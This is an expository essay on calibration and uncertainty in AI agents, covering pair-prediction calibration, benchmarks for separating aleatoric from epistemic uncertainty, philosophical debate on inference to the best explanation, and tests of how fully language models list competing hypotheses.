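Higher-order calibration extends the two-label case studied in *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024). *Experts Don't Cheat* trains a model to predict two independent answers to the same question, giving it one answer while it predicts the other. If the model already has the true probabilities, the first answer doesn't help it predict the second, so a shift in its prediction means it lacked some knowledge about the case.

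Suppose a model gives 70% to a group of cases, half of which have a true probability of 90% and half 50%. After it sees one "yes", the case is more likely to be one of the 90% ones, and the chance that the next answer is also "yes" rises to

(0.9² + 0.5²) / (0.9 + 0.5) = 75.7%

The epistemic variance, which is the variance of the true probabilities around the model's prediction, follows from the size of the shift:

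V = 0.70 × (0.757 − 0.70) = 0.04

If every case in the group had a true probability of 70%, there would be no shift and V would be zero. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on pairs of answers if and only if it gets both the average probability and this variance right, a property they call second-order calibration. For such a model, the true probability is within √(V/0.05) of the stated one in at least 95% of cases with a given V. This margin is ten percentage points for V = 0.0005 and 89 points for V = 0.04. From a margin as wide as 89 points, a user learns only that the 70% may be far from the true probability.

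They compared pair prediction with other methods on CIFAR-10H and on a harder version, with extra classes and with the middle of each picture scrambled. The figures below are sums over the classes, and a second-order calibrated method would have equal numbers in each pair of columns:

| Method | Reported variance, original | Actual squared error, original | Reported variance, harder | Actual squared error, harder |
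|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction (best version) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its members disagreed no more than before because they had all failed to learn the same thing. Disagreement between members shows what an ensemble hasn't learned only where the members make different errors.

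The method also works on text, at least on a small scale. Johnson and colleagues trained a language model with 19 million parameters to make true statements about the digits of π. The model might give a sentence a low probability because it hasn't learned the digit, or because there are many true things to say about it. To separate the two, they divided the sentence's probability by its probability after the model is shown the same sentence as another person's answer. Asked about digit 2,506, which it had not learned, the model gave "Sure, that's six" a probability of 0.8%, which rose to 3.2% after it was shown that answer, for a ratio of 0.25. For "That's an even number" the ratio was 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected for a guess between odd and even.

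For a calibrated model, the share of false statements can't exceed one minus the average ratio. In the experiment, the share was usually a little below that limit. Discarding answers with poor ratios left about as few false statements as other common filters, or fewer. A calibrated model's ratio never exceeds 1, but a few garbled sentences had ratios of 10,000 or more.

In their last experiment, an agent has to reach a goal on the far side of a frozen lake, part of which is unsafe to cross. The experts it learns from always know where the unsafe patch is, but the agent sees it only half the time. An agent trained by plain imitation would cross at random when it couldn't see the patch. The agent trained on pairs of expert routes, and restricted to routes with a ratio close to 1, crossed the lake when it could see the patch and went around when it couldn't.

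The agent was missing an observation. Pair prediction classed the resulting uncertainty as epistemic, whereas the entropy formula applied to an ensemble would class it as aleatoric if every member knew how often each patch is unsafe. The methods differ here because the researchers took both routes in a pair from a lake with the same unsafe patch, so one route contained information about the other. If the patch had moved between the two routes, pair prediction would have classed the same uncertainty as aleatoric. Anyone who collects repeated labels chooses, perhaps without noticing, which facts to hold fixed, and that choice determines which uncertainty counts as epistemic and which as aleatoric.

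### What repeated labels can't certify

Many outcomes happen only once, so they can't provide repeated labels. Two doctors can give opinions on a scan of a broken bone, but the bone heals or fails to heal only once. Ahdritz and colleagues name health outcomes as a case where their method doesn't apply, and argue that no other method could do better without further assumptions if the model can't tell the cases apart. Repeated labels are easy to get when a small model learns from a larger one, which can answer the same question many times. But those labels show the spread of the larger model's answers, which may have little to do with the spread of real outcomes.

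The labels also have to be independent. If the second doctor has read the first one's notes, the two will agree too often, and the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty will be too low.

Even a perfect result is only an average over a group. Suppose half the scans in a set are too blurred to read, a quarter clearly call for a cast and a quarter clearly don't. A model that can't tell them apart should report one bit of uncertainty, half of it aleatoric and half epistemic. This report is correct on average but wrong for every scan, because each blurred scan has a full bit of aleatoric uncertainty and each clear one has none. A model that puts all the world's scans into one group and always predicts the overall mixture is perfectly higher-order calibrated, but its reports are useless for telling scans apart.

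An accurate estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is also not enough to show that the mixture is right. Ahdritz and colleagues describe a predictor for cases whose outcomes are certain. It is always certain of the wrong outcome, yet its estimate of zero aleatoric uncertainty is always correct.

For an agent that has to decide what to do next, the method's most serious limit is that it divides uncertainty into only two kinds. In the server outage, each failure has one real cause, and any two technicians who opened the machine would name the same one, so the true probability of a disk failure is either 100% or 0%. An agent that is 70% sure the disk failed should put 70% of the weight on 100% and 30% on 0% in cases A, B and C alike. Higher-order calibration therefore classes all of the uncertainty as epistemic in each case, whereas the ensemble classed it all as aleatoric. The engineer still can't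 tell whether there is a log worth opening.

### Changing one cause at a time

A tester who controls the evidence can check the finer claims directly, by changing one cause of uncertainty and watching which part of the agent's report moves. The basic changes are to withhold a fact, to add a rival hypothesis that fits the evidence, and to add measurement error. In the outage, a tester could make all of them through the log, starting from a base rate of 70% for disk failures:

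| State of the log | Chance of a disk failure | What the agent should report |
|---|---|---|
| Read, and it names the disk | 100% | No uncertainty |
| Unread | 70% | A missing observation that would settle the question |
| Overwritten with traces that fit either fault | 70% | Ambiguous hypotheses, and nothing left to read |
| Read, and it names the disk, but logs name the wrong part 30% of the time | 84.5% | Noise, which an independent reading would reduce |

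The most informative change is from an unread log to an overwritten one. The agent's stated confidence should stay at 70%, but its explanation should change completely. An agent that based its explanations only on its percentage would give the same explanation both times.

This check also works for events that happen only once, since the tester can supply the missing fact and see what difference it makes. An agent that expects the log to settle the question is in effect predicting that its Brier score will fall from 0.21 to zero once it reads the log, and the tester can check that prediction over many outages. Some medical tests of language models use a similar design, with vignettes that contain graded amounts of evidence.

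For image classifiers and similar models, researchers have mostly changed the training data instead of the individual case. The most systematic study is de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues' *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). In one experiment, they trained models on 1% to 100% of the data. More data should reduce the epistemic estimate without changing the aleatoric one. In the other, they randomly swapped the labels of 0% to 100% of the examples, which should raise the aleatoric estimate without changing the epistemic one.

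They distinguish two requirements. Consistency means that each estimate moves with its own cause, and orthogonality means that it doesn't move with the other. Consistency alone is easy to fake, because an agent that reports its total uncertainty under both names will pass. Their score, the uncertainty disentanglement error, covers both requirements:

error = ¼ × (|r(a, A) − 1| + |r(e, E) − 1| + |r(a, E)| + |r(e, A)|)

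Here a and e are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, A and E are the true quantities, and r is a correlation. The model's loss of accuracy in the matching experiment serves as a proxy for each true quantity. A perfect score is 0, and a useless report scores about 0.5. An agent that reports one total twice gets about 0.5 because the last two terms are each 1, and an agent that reports random numbers gets about 0.5 because the first two terms are each 1.

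By that standard the results are poor. With the entropy formula, average scores over four datasets ranged from 0.363 for the best method to 0.460 for the worst, and ensembles scored 0.434. Another approach, in which the network directly estimates the variance of its outputs, scored between 0.507 and 0.729. The entropy formula scored poorly almost entirely because of orthogonality. An ensemble trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, did better, at 0.248. Its epistemic estimate was close to ideal, with a correlation of only 0.015 with label noise, but its aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.947 with the amount of training data.

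When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained network instead of training separate networks from scratch, the error rose from 0.332 to 0.545, and the epistemic estimate's correlation with label noise rose from 0.312 to 0.985. This should worry people who work with language models, because ensembles of these models usually start from shared pretrained weights too. The experiment used a small image classifier, so the result may not hold for language models, but there is no good reason to assume that they do better.

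The score compares averages over whole datasets, so a good result doesn't show that the parts are right for an individual case. It also penalises a rise in the epistemic estimate in the label-swapping experiment. A correct estimate ought to rise a little there, because noisy labels make the underlying pattern harder to learn.

### Does correlation between the parts mean failure?

A simpler test is to compute both estimates for many inputs and see whether they rise and fall together. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran this test in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, the source of the high correlations that Kirchhof and colleagues cite. On ImageNet, the entropy formula's two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods the formula applied to. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the formula fails to separate anything.

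De Jong and colleagues object that the true quantities may also be correlated. Unclear photographs are often rare ones too, in which case good estimates of the two parts should be correlated. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) takes the same position. But Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They estimated that at most 0.45 of the correlation on ImageNet was unavoidable, and they found two estimates with a correlation of only 0.15. One was the uncertainty of an ordinary network, and the other measured how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. The second measure was trained on the same type of corrupted images used in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption became more severe, so the pair is better as evidence that low correlation is possible than as a method to adopt. The estimate of 0.45 is also less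 reliable than it looks, because it depends on the models' own epistemic estimates.

Resolving the dispute required data with known true uncertainties. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) supplied such data by taking the inputs of 13 real datasets and generating the outcomes from specified random processes. This made it possible to calculate exactly how uncertain a learner should be after seeing a given sample. Mucsányi co-wrote the paper, and its results partly vindicate his critics. The true correlation between noise and the spread of explanations that fit the data averaged 0.42. For 15 of the 16 method variants compared, the correlation between the two estimates was within 0.15 of the true one. The remaining variant's two estimates ranked the cases identically.

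The estimates were still not very accurate. Among the 17 methods tested, the rank correlation with the truth ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Part of the reason is that epistemic uncertainty itself has two components. For squared error, Wizgall and colleagues split an agent's expected loss as

loss = noise + spread of the explanations that fit the data + (the agent's prediction − the best prediction from the data)²

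The last term is the agent's failure to make good use of what it has seen. If the networks in an ensemble are too simple for their task, they can agree closely and all be wrong, as they did on the scrambled pictures. Every method tracked the spread alone better than the spread and this failure combined. Measured against the combination, the methods' estimates were again too strongly correlated with each other.

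Wizgall and colleagues also found that indirect tests can mislead. They trained models on white wines and checked whether epistemic uncertainty was higher for red ones. The two methods that had tracked the true uncertainty best scored about 0.98, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, those two methods fell to about 0.54 and ensembles scored highest. All of this work involved predicting numbers from tables, so it provides little direct evidence about agents that answer in text.

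If one calculation can't produce two good estimates, they can be trained separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each estimate its own parameters, with prediction error as the epistemic target and persistent disagreement over labels as the aleatoric target. On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the estimates without making the predictions worse. Low correlation is weak evidence of good estimates, since Wizgall and colleagues found that the least correlated estimates were not the most accurate. The better evidence is that the aleatoric estimate followed the ambiguity of the labels, while the epistemic one was more sensitive to errors and to the amount of data. The aleatoric target usually requires several labels per case.

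Language models face a version of the same problem when a question has several right answers, such as "What is an animal that lives in the desert?" *MAQA* (2024) found that, for models of that time, common uncertainty scores predicted errors less well on such questions than on questions with a single right answer. The drop was larger than on AmbigQA, an older dataset whose questions have several answers because their wording is ambiguous. Johnson and colleagues' ratio corrects for the number of right answers in principle, but only if the model has trained on pairs of answers to the same question.

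## Why inference to the best explanation strains calibration

To diagnose the server outage, the agent had to reason from an effect back to its cause. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term abduction for this kind of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives his schema, in which someone observes a surprising fact, the fact would be "a matter of course" if a certain hypothesis were true, and so there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that people can't arrive at new ideas this way, because the schema's second step already contains the hypothesis.

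Peirce used the word "abduction" mainly for forming hypotheses. Most philosophers now use it for judging them, and treat it as another name for inference to the best explanation, a term Gilbert Harman introduced in 1965. In Harman's definition (quoted in *Inferring and Explaining*), one infers that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis. Peter Lipton later described two stages, in which people first produce a short list of plausible hypotheses and then choose the best one. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two stages to organise research on abduction in language models.

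Inference to the best explanation produces a hypothesis without a probability. An agent that reaches its diagnosis this way must still choose a number for its confidence report, and mistakes in selecting the hypothesis or choosing the number can make the reported confidence too high.

### When the truth is not on the list

Harman's definition requires comparing a hypothesis with every possible rival, but people can only compare the ones they have thought of. Van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), objected that the winner may therefore be "the best of a bad lot". To believe the winner, one must already think that the true hypothesis is more likely than not to be among those considered, and comparing them provides no evidence of that.

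The effect on a confidence report is easy to calculate. Suppose that servers can fail for many reasons but the agent has thought only of disks and networks. Each cause has a prior, which is its probability before the evidence, and a likelihood, which is the probability of seeing this evidence if that cause is the real one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the total:

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior, list only | Posterior, everything included |
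|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 80% | 54% |
| Network | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 20% | 14% |
| Anything else | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | not considered | 32% |

An agent that considers only its list divides 0.20 by 0.25 and reports 80%. The right total is 0.37, which gives 54%. Over many such outages, the agent's 80% reports would be right 54% of the time, and their Brier score would be 0.316, worse than answering "50%" every time.

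The correct probability for the leading explanation is the agent's figure multiplied by the probability that the true explanation is on the list, which here gives 0.80 × 0.68 = 0.544. The leading explanation therefore cannot be more probable than the list as a whole, however far ahead it is of the others on the list.

An agent that considers only the listed causes can also miss signs that the list is incomplete. Suppose the evidence were ten times less likely under both listed causes, with likelihoods of 0.05 and 0.025. The agent would still report an 80% probability of disk failure, because the ratio between the two likelihoods is unchanged. If it included unlisted causes, the probability would be 14%. Evidence that fits neither listed cause should make the agent look for a third, but dividing by the list's total removes that information.

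Omitting a hypothesis also distorts an agent's report of the source of its uncertainty. In case B of the outage, where the traces fit either fault, an agent that considered only a disk fault would report 100% confidence in it and no ambiguity.

### Replies to the bad lot objection

Van Fraassen considered and rejected several replies. One is that people are naturally good at thinking of the right hypotheses, perhaps because they evolved to be. He answered that natural selection favored past success, which is no guide to whether our new theories are true. Another is that people often have to choose from the hypotheses they have. Van Fraassen agreed, but argued that a forced choice reveals little about belief. In an example from William James, a walker stranded in the mountains jumps over a crevasse because spending the night there would almost certainly be fatal too. She can jump without thinking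 she is likely to make it. Similarly, an agent that must replace one part immediately can sensibly replace the disk, but it should still report 54%.

Van Fraassen also made a bolder argument, that our best explanation is probably false. Many theories that nobody has formulated probably explain the evidence equally well. They disagree with each other, so most of them are false, and we know nothing that distinguishes ours from the rest. David Armstrong thought that van Fraassen was "having a bit of fun" with this. Van Fraassen admitted that he thought he knew what was wrong with the argument, but held that defenders of inference to the best explanation could not answer it on their own terms. The argument has little force against an agent with good base rates, because these would help distinguish one explanation from the rest.

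Adding "none of the above" to the list makes it complete by definition. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) points out that "none of the above" makes no definite predictions, so nobody can say how well it explains anything. In the outage, the last row of the table gives its likelihood as 0.3, but the agent doesn't know the true value. If it were 0, the probability of a disk failure would be 80%, and if it were 1, the probability would be 31%. With the row added, the agent knows that 80% is the upper limit, but not where in that range the answer lies.

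Other philosophers change the conclusion instead. Theo Kuipers proposed inferring only that the best hypothesis is closer to the truth than its listed rivals. In the outage case, such a comparative claim still holds despite the omission, because a disk failure is four times as probable as a network failure whether or not the agent considers other causes. Alan Musgrave and Lipton proposed accepting the best explanation only if it is also good enough in itself, though no one has given a general test for "good enough". A low likelihood is not enough by itself to reject an explanation, because any long, detailed log is improbable under every hypothesis, including the true one.

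Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* calls replies "revisionary" if they reformulate inference to the best explanation and "reactionary" if they reject the bad lot objection altogether. Davey's *There Are No Bad Lots* argues that the objection refutes only badly formulated versions of the inference. The revisionary side is right about what matters for calibration, because an agent that states 80% when the correct figure is 54% has made an error whether or not the inference is a good rule.

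In 2006, Kyle Stanford used the history of science to support this worry. Scientists often settle on a theory by eliminating its rivals, and in the past they have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence supported just as well. Stanford concluded that current theories in fundamental science very likely have such unconceived alternatives too. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* replies that it is unclear which parts of science the argument covers, and that a general duty to withhold belief could disrupt scientific work. Stanford accepts that elimination usually works in everyday settings, where people can think of all the relevant possibilities.

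Most work for learned agents falls between these two settings, and the real cause comes to light often, unlike in fundamental science. If engineers record the true cause of each outage, they can count how often it was missing from the agent's list, which gives the prior of 0.4 in the last row of the table. They can also count how many of those outages left the same traces, which gives the 0.3. An agent whose lists are frequently incomplete can then lower its confidence by the right amount without knowing what it has missed. This works only while new failures resemble old ones, and it doesn't help with a hypothesis that engineers have also failed to consider. A more direct approach, used in some medical tests, is to remove the correct diagnosis from the options.

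### Satisfying explanations and probable ones

An agent can list every possible explanation and still choose badly among them. Lipton distinguished the "loveliest" explanation, which would provide the most understanding if it were true, from the "likeliest", which is most probably true. He hoped that loveliness would be a guide to likelihood. When it isn't, a confidence report based on loveliness will be wrong.

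Extra detail can make an explanation better without making it more probable. "The disk failed after last night's update triggered a known bug" explains more than "the disk failed", and an engineer would probably find it more satisfying. But it can't be more probable, because it is true only in some of the cases in which the shorter explanation is true. Van Fraassen used this point to argue that explanatory power can't be evidence of truth in general, since a better explanation has to be more informative and a more informative theory has more ways to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is clear only when one theory adds something to another. Einstein's special relativity and Lorentz's theory of the ether make the same predictions, and it isn't obvious that the better explanation has more ways to be false. This reply defends comparisons between separate theories,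 but language models constantly deal with explanations that add to one another, since they can always add another plausible detail to a diagnosis.

Simplicity also makes explanations attractive. Lombrozo found in 2007 that people sometimes greatly overrate the probability of simple explanations compared with complicated ones. Explaining a hypothesis can raise people's confidence in it. In the experiments Koehler surveyed in 1991, people who could think of an explanation for a possible event tended to overestimate its probability.

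If language models behave in the same way, asking one to explain its diagnosis before rating it would inflate the rating. Koehler's finding is about people, so this is a hypothesis to test, but an older experiment shows that models can easily provide the raw material. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models everyday questions about cause and effect, each with two possible answers. The models had to write an explanation in favour of each answer as a chain of if-then steps. A separate system, IBE-Eval, then scored the explanations on four qualities:

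- *Consistency*: whether a logic program can derive the answer from the steps.
- *Parsimony*: how few steps the derivation needs, and how few new concepts the explanation introduces.
- *Coherence*: how strongly the "if" part of each step supports the "then" part, according to a model trained to judge this.
- *Uncertainty*: how many hedging words, such as "probably" or "could be", the explanation contains.

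Choosing the more consistent explanation gave the right answer 51% to 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, because the models wrote valid arguments for wrong answers about as often as for right ones. Explanations of wrong answers needed about 6% more steps and 10% more new concepts. Hedging was the best single predictor of a wrong answer, with an accuracy of up to 70%. Combining all four qualities raised accuracy to at most 77%, while human judges scored between 90% and 100%.

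These models are long out of date, and the system didn't check whether the explanations were factually correct. But the experiment separates two things that users tend to confuse: an explanation's logical validity, which barely helped predict whether the answer was right, and the model's choice of words, which contained some information about its uncertainty.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models carry out only the first stage of abduction, producing candidate explanations that resemble those in their training text without checking them against the world. They make an exception for models connected to other systems, which covers any agent that can open a log or run a test. For an agent without tools, their argument is a reason to distrust its explanations, but it doesn't settle whether its percentages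 are calibrated, because that depends on whether they match how often its answers are right, however it produced them.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies Lipton's distinction to a more recent model and argues that training on text that people find compelling favours lovely explanations over likely ones. In the experiments, the model's two tasks were to adjust the instructions a compiler uses to turn source code into a fast program and to choose settings for training a neural network. In each round, the model made a change and explained why. The change counted as a success if performance improved, and the explanation as correct if the quantity the model had named moved as predicted.

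| Task | Actions that succeeded | Explanations that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler tuning | 72% | 41% |
| Neural-network settings | 60% | 90% |

On one program, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted that its changes would reduce cache misses, which make a processor wait for slower memory. The program got faster by at most 1.3%, but the cache-miss rate stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%. In the neural-network task, the model correctly attributed unstable training to its choice of training algorithm, but its fix increased the error on held-out data by 52%.

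Chacón Sartori suggests that the difference depends on what the model can observe. Processor counters give only indirect clues about why a program is slow, so the model relies on rules of thumb that often work for reasons it misidentifies. Training curves show much more directly what has gone wrong, but not what will fix it. This explanation is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in the number of possible actions and in how good the rules of thumb are. The experiments don't test the claim about lovely explanations, because they didn't measure how satisfying the explanations were. Chacón Sartori puts the error in the explanation scores at 10 to 15 points.

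Even with those limits, the gap is a reason why an agent should report its confidence in the diagnosis and in the repair separately. "I am 70% sure" could refer to either. For compiler tuning, 72% would have been about right for the repair but far too high for the diagnosis.

### Losing track of how close the contest was

Choosing the best explanation also discards how much more probable it was than the alternatives. An agent will choose the first of three hypotheses whether their probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25% or 90%, 6% and 4%. If it keeps only its choice, it can't recover the difference when someone later asks how sure it is. It will also be overconfident in anything it builds on that conclusion. For example, three independent conclusions that are each 80% likely have only a 51% chance of all being true.

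Van Fraassen's example is a horse race. Suppose you think that one of the first six horses will probably win and that No. 1 is the best of them. No. 1's chance could still be only 20%, against 15% for each of the other five, so you may not want to predict that it will win. If you look away and hear a great cheer at the finish, the best explanation is that No. 1 won, but you are no more entitled to say that it has won than you were to predict it.

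Some training methods are designed to make a model strongly favour one explanation. In *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning Exploiting Mutually Exclusive Explanations*, Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to choose between explanations of everyday events without telling it which were right. At first the model rated all the explanations about equally, so they added a penalty on the entropy of its posterior. Accuracy rose from 57% to 72% on a test with two explanations per story.

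The penalty makes sense on that test because the test's designers made sure that exactly one explanation was right. In case B of the outage, the same penalty would push the agent away from the correct 70% and towards certainty. Zhao and colleagues allow for several plausible explanations by penalising entropy only above a limit that depends on how many there are, but someone has to supply that number. People also often disagree about what is plausible, as in a check the paper cites, where five annotators disagreed about 62% of 1,365 explanations. The paper's results are for accuracy, and a method that improves accuracy by forcing a choice can easily make calibration worse.

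### Should the best explanation get a bonus?

A more careful version of inference to the best explanation keeps the probabilities but gives the best explanation some extra weight. Van Fraassen described such a rule in order to attack it, and Igor Douven later defended it. For hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ and evidence E,

new P(Hᵢ) = [P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) + f(Hᵢ, E)] / Σⱼ [P(Hⱼ) × P(E | Hⱼ) + f(Hⱼ, E)]

Here f is a bonus for the hypothesis that best explains the evidence, and zero for the others. If there is no bonus, this is Bayes' rule.

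Van Fraassen argues that any such rule is either redundant, because it agrees with Bayes' rule, or incoherent, because someone who follows it will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. In case C of the outage, for example, when the sensor indicates the disk, Bayes' rule raises the agent's confidence in the disk explanation from 50% to 0.35 / 0.50, or 70%. With a bonus of 0.1 for the disk, it rises to 0.45 / 0.60, or 75%.

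A bookmaker who knows the agent's rule can exploit the gap. Before the reading, the bookmaker buys a ticket from the agent that pays $1 if the disk has failed, but the sale is cancelled and the price refunded if the sensor indicates the network. The agent considers 70 cents fair because, at this point, it thinks a reading of "disk" would be right 70% of the time. The bookmaker also pays 70 cents for a $1 ticket on the network, refunded if the sensor indicates the disk. The reading cancels one of the two sales. The agent now values the remaining ticket at 75 cents and buys it back at that price, losing 5 cents whichever fault is present and whatever the sensor indicated.

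The agent is also miscalibrated, since it reports 75% and is right 70% of the time. Its Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.2125.

Defenders of the bonus have several answers. Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms pointed out that a loss in one respect may be worth accepting for a gain in another. Douven argued that one can't judge a rule for changing beliefs apart from the rules for acting on them, and described a coherent combination that includes a bonus. This combination may protect the agent from bookmakers, but it doesn't help a user who treats the agent's 75% as an accurate probability.

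Douven's main answer is that the bonus can lead agents to the truth faster. In his simulations, agents watched tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and those that used the bonus on average assigned a high probability to the true bias sooner. In an experiment, he also found that people who gave more weight to explanatory considerations tended to make more accurate probability judgements.

Speed and calibration are different goals, though. Bayes' rule gives the lowest Brier score on average if the agent's priors match how often each hypothesis is true and its likelihoods are correct. If the priors or likelihoods are wrong, a bonus for the best explanation can improve the score, but only if it happens to correct the error. Real agents often have wrong priors or likelihoods, which is a reason to measure and correct the error rather than favour whichever hypothesis explains best.

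Lipton suggested a compromise in which explanatory considerations help to set the priors and likelihoods, and the agent then updates by Bayes' rule. This avoids the Dutch book but doesn't guarantee calibration, because an agent that gives lovely hypotheses high priors will be overconfident about them if they are true less often than those priors imply.

### When the evidence itself is uncertain

The simulations most relevant to noise come from Trpin and Pellert, in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations* (2019). Two simulated agents try to work out which of eleven coins a magician is tossing, with chances of heads from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The room is dim, so they are only partly sure how each toss landed. One agent uses Jeffrey conditionalization, the standard extension of Bayes' rule to uncertain evidence. It works out what it would believe if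 the toss were heads and if it were tails, and averages the two according to how sure it is of each. The other agent does the same but adds a bonus of 0.1 for the coin that best fits the tosses so far. In 55,000 runs of up to 1,500 tosses, the first coin to which each agent gave a probability above 95% was:

| Outcome | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| The right coin | 16% | 49% |
| A wrong coin | 24% | 30% |
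| None | 60% | 20% |

After 1,000 tosses, the Brier score summed over all eleven coins averaged 0.02 with the bonus and 1.06 without it. Trpin and Pellert conclude that the bonus is well worth the risk of incoherence.

But neither agent was close to calibrated when its confidence first passed 95%. The agent with the bonus was right in 62% of the runs in which it passed 95%, and the other agent in 40%. A Bayesian agent with correct priors and likelihoods would have been right at least 95% of the time, so something else must have gone wrong.

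The likely cause is how the simulation handles poor light. An agent may be only 80% sure of what it saw, but its impression always favours the side on which the coin really landed, so the agents underrate how reliable their impressions are. If a coin always lands heads, the agent without the bonus sees "80% heads" every time, comes to expect heads about 80% of the time, and stops learning. The bonus helps because it depends on the result that looks most likely on each toss, which is always the true one. With real noise, one in five of those impressions would be wrong. An agent that knew this could treat each impression as a reading from an 80% reliable sensor and apply Bayes' rule. A coin that always lands heads would then look like heads in 80% of tosses, and one that lands heads 90% of the time would look like heads in 74%, so enough tosses would separate them. The simulation is good evidence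 that a bonus can compensate for misjudged evidence, but weak evidence that it beats a correct treatment of noise.

Dellsén and Trpin's later study, *Testing Abductions From Uncertain Evidence*, fixes this problem. In it, an observation that an agent is 80% sure of is wrong 20% of the time. The agents state which hypothesis they accept instead of giving probabilities, and they follow one of three rules. Suppose an agent hears a thud, finds the bins knocked over, and may also have heard a car door slam. Under the basic rule, the agent treats the slam as certain and concludes that a person did it. Under the filtered rule, the agent ignores the slam and concludes that a raccoon did it. Under the cautious rule, which Dellsén had proposed earlier, the agent accepts only what follows both from the best explanation with the uncertain evidence and from the best explanation without it. The agent therefore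 concludes that a person or a raccoon did it, and not the wind.

Dellsén and Trpin tested the rules on coin tosses in 780 combinations of settings. A rule lost points for a false conclusion and gained points for a true one, with more points for ruling out more rival hypotheses, so the cautious rule couldn't win merely by drawing vague conclusions. With ten tosses, seven possible coins and equal rewards and penalties, the cautious rule scored best, especially when it treated observations below 80% certainty as uncertain. It also did best with eleven possible coins. With only three, the bolder rules often scored higher, because the coins were so different that even unreliable evidence usually identified the right one.

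The cautious rule outputs no probabilities, but unlike a single percentage, it identifies both the rival hypotheses and the noisy observation that decides between them. Given the answer "a person if the door slam was real, otherwise a raccoon", a listener knows to ask the neighbours about the car. The rule needs a complete list of hypotheses to work, which the simulations always provided. All three rules would miss a cause that wasn't on the list, such as a fox knocking over the bins.

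## Tests in which several explanations fit the evidence

Outside a simulation, an agent has to write its own list of hypotheses. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, measured how much of the list language models can produce. They used puzzles small enough for a computer to enumerate every hypothesis that fits the evidence:

- *Causal graphs.* The model learns which parts of a system change when someone disturbs one part, and proposes a diagram of what causes what. Suppose disturbing A changes B and C, disturbing B changes C, and disturbing C changes nothing. A chain from A to B to C fits, and so does the same chain with an extra arrow straight from A to C.
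- *Block structures.* The model sees stacks of blocks from above and proposes a height for each. If there are three stacks, each of one to three blocks, 27 structures fit.
- *Genetic rules.* The model sees which combinations of parental traits produce a trait in the offspring, and proposes a logical formula that would give those results.

Chen and colleagues asked for as many hypotheses as there were valid ones and computed three scores. If the model makes N proposals and M hypotheses are valid, then

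validity = (valid proposals) / N

uniqueness = (proposals that do not repeat an earlier one) / N

recovery = (valid proposals that do not repeat an earlier one) / M

Suppose ten hypotheses fit the evidence and a model makes ten proposals. Eight are valid, but three of the eight are repeats, and the two invalid proposals differ from each other. Validity is 80%, uniqueness is 70% and recovery is 50%.

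### Why long lists stay incomplete

The best models in the study, all from 2025, recovered nearly everything in small puzzles but much less in large ones:

| Puzzle | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs, six parts | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Causal graphs, 160 valid hypotheses | 71.2% | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Block structures, 27 valid hypotheses | 98.8% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
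| Block structures, 125 valid hypotheses | 75.2% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| Genetic rules, hardest level | 48.0% | 47.4% | 36.5% |

In the puzzles with 160 and 125 valid hypotheses, every proposal from these models fit the evidence, and the models fell short only because they repeated proposals. On the genetic rules, they also proposed many formulas that contradicted the evidence.

Chen and colleagues explain the repetition with a simple model of sampling. Let p(h) be the chance that the model proposes hypothesis h on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent,

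expected recovery = (1/M) × Σₕ [1 − (1 − p(h))ᴺ]

Suppose 160 hypotheses are valid and the model proposes the same ten of them 95% of the time. In 160 attempts, it will find on average at most those ten plus 160 × 0.05 = 8 others, or 11% of the total. Another 160 attempts would add, on average, at most eight more. If more hypotheses were valid, the same ten would be a smaller share of them.

This can't be the full explanation, because the model received its earlier proposals at each step, so its attempts were not independent. A uniform sampler with no memory would recover only 1 − (1 − 1/160)¹⁶⁰ = 63% of the 160 causal graphs in 160 attempts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both beat that. At least some of the repetition must come from failing to check the long list of earlier proposals in the prompt, which seems easier to fix than a strong preference for a few hypotheses. A program that rejects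 duplicates would help.

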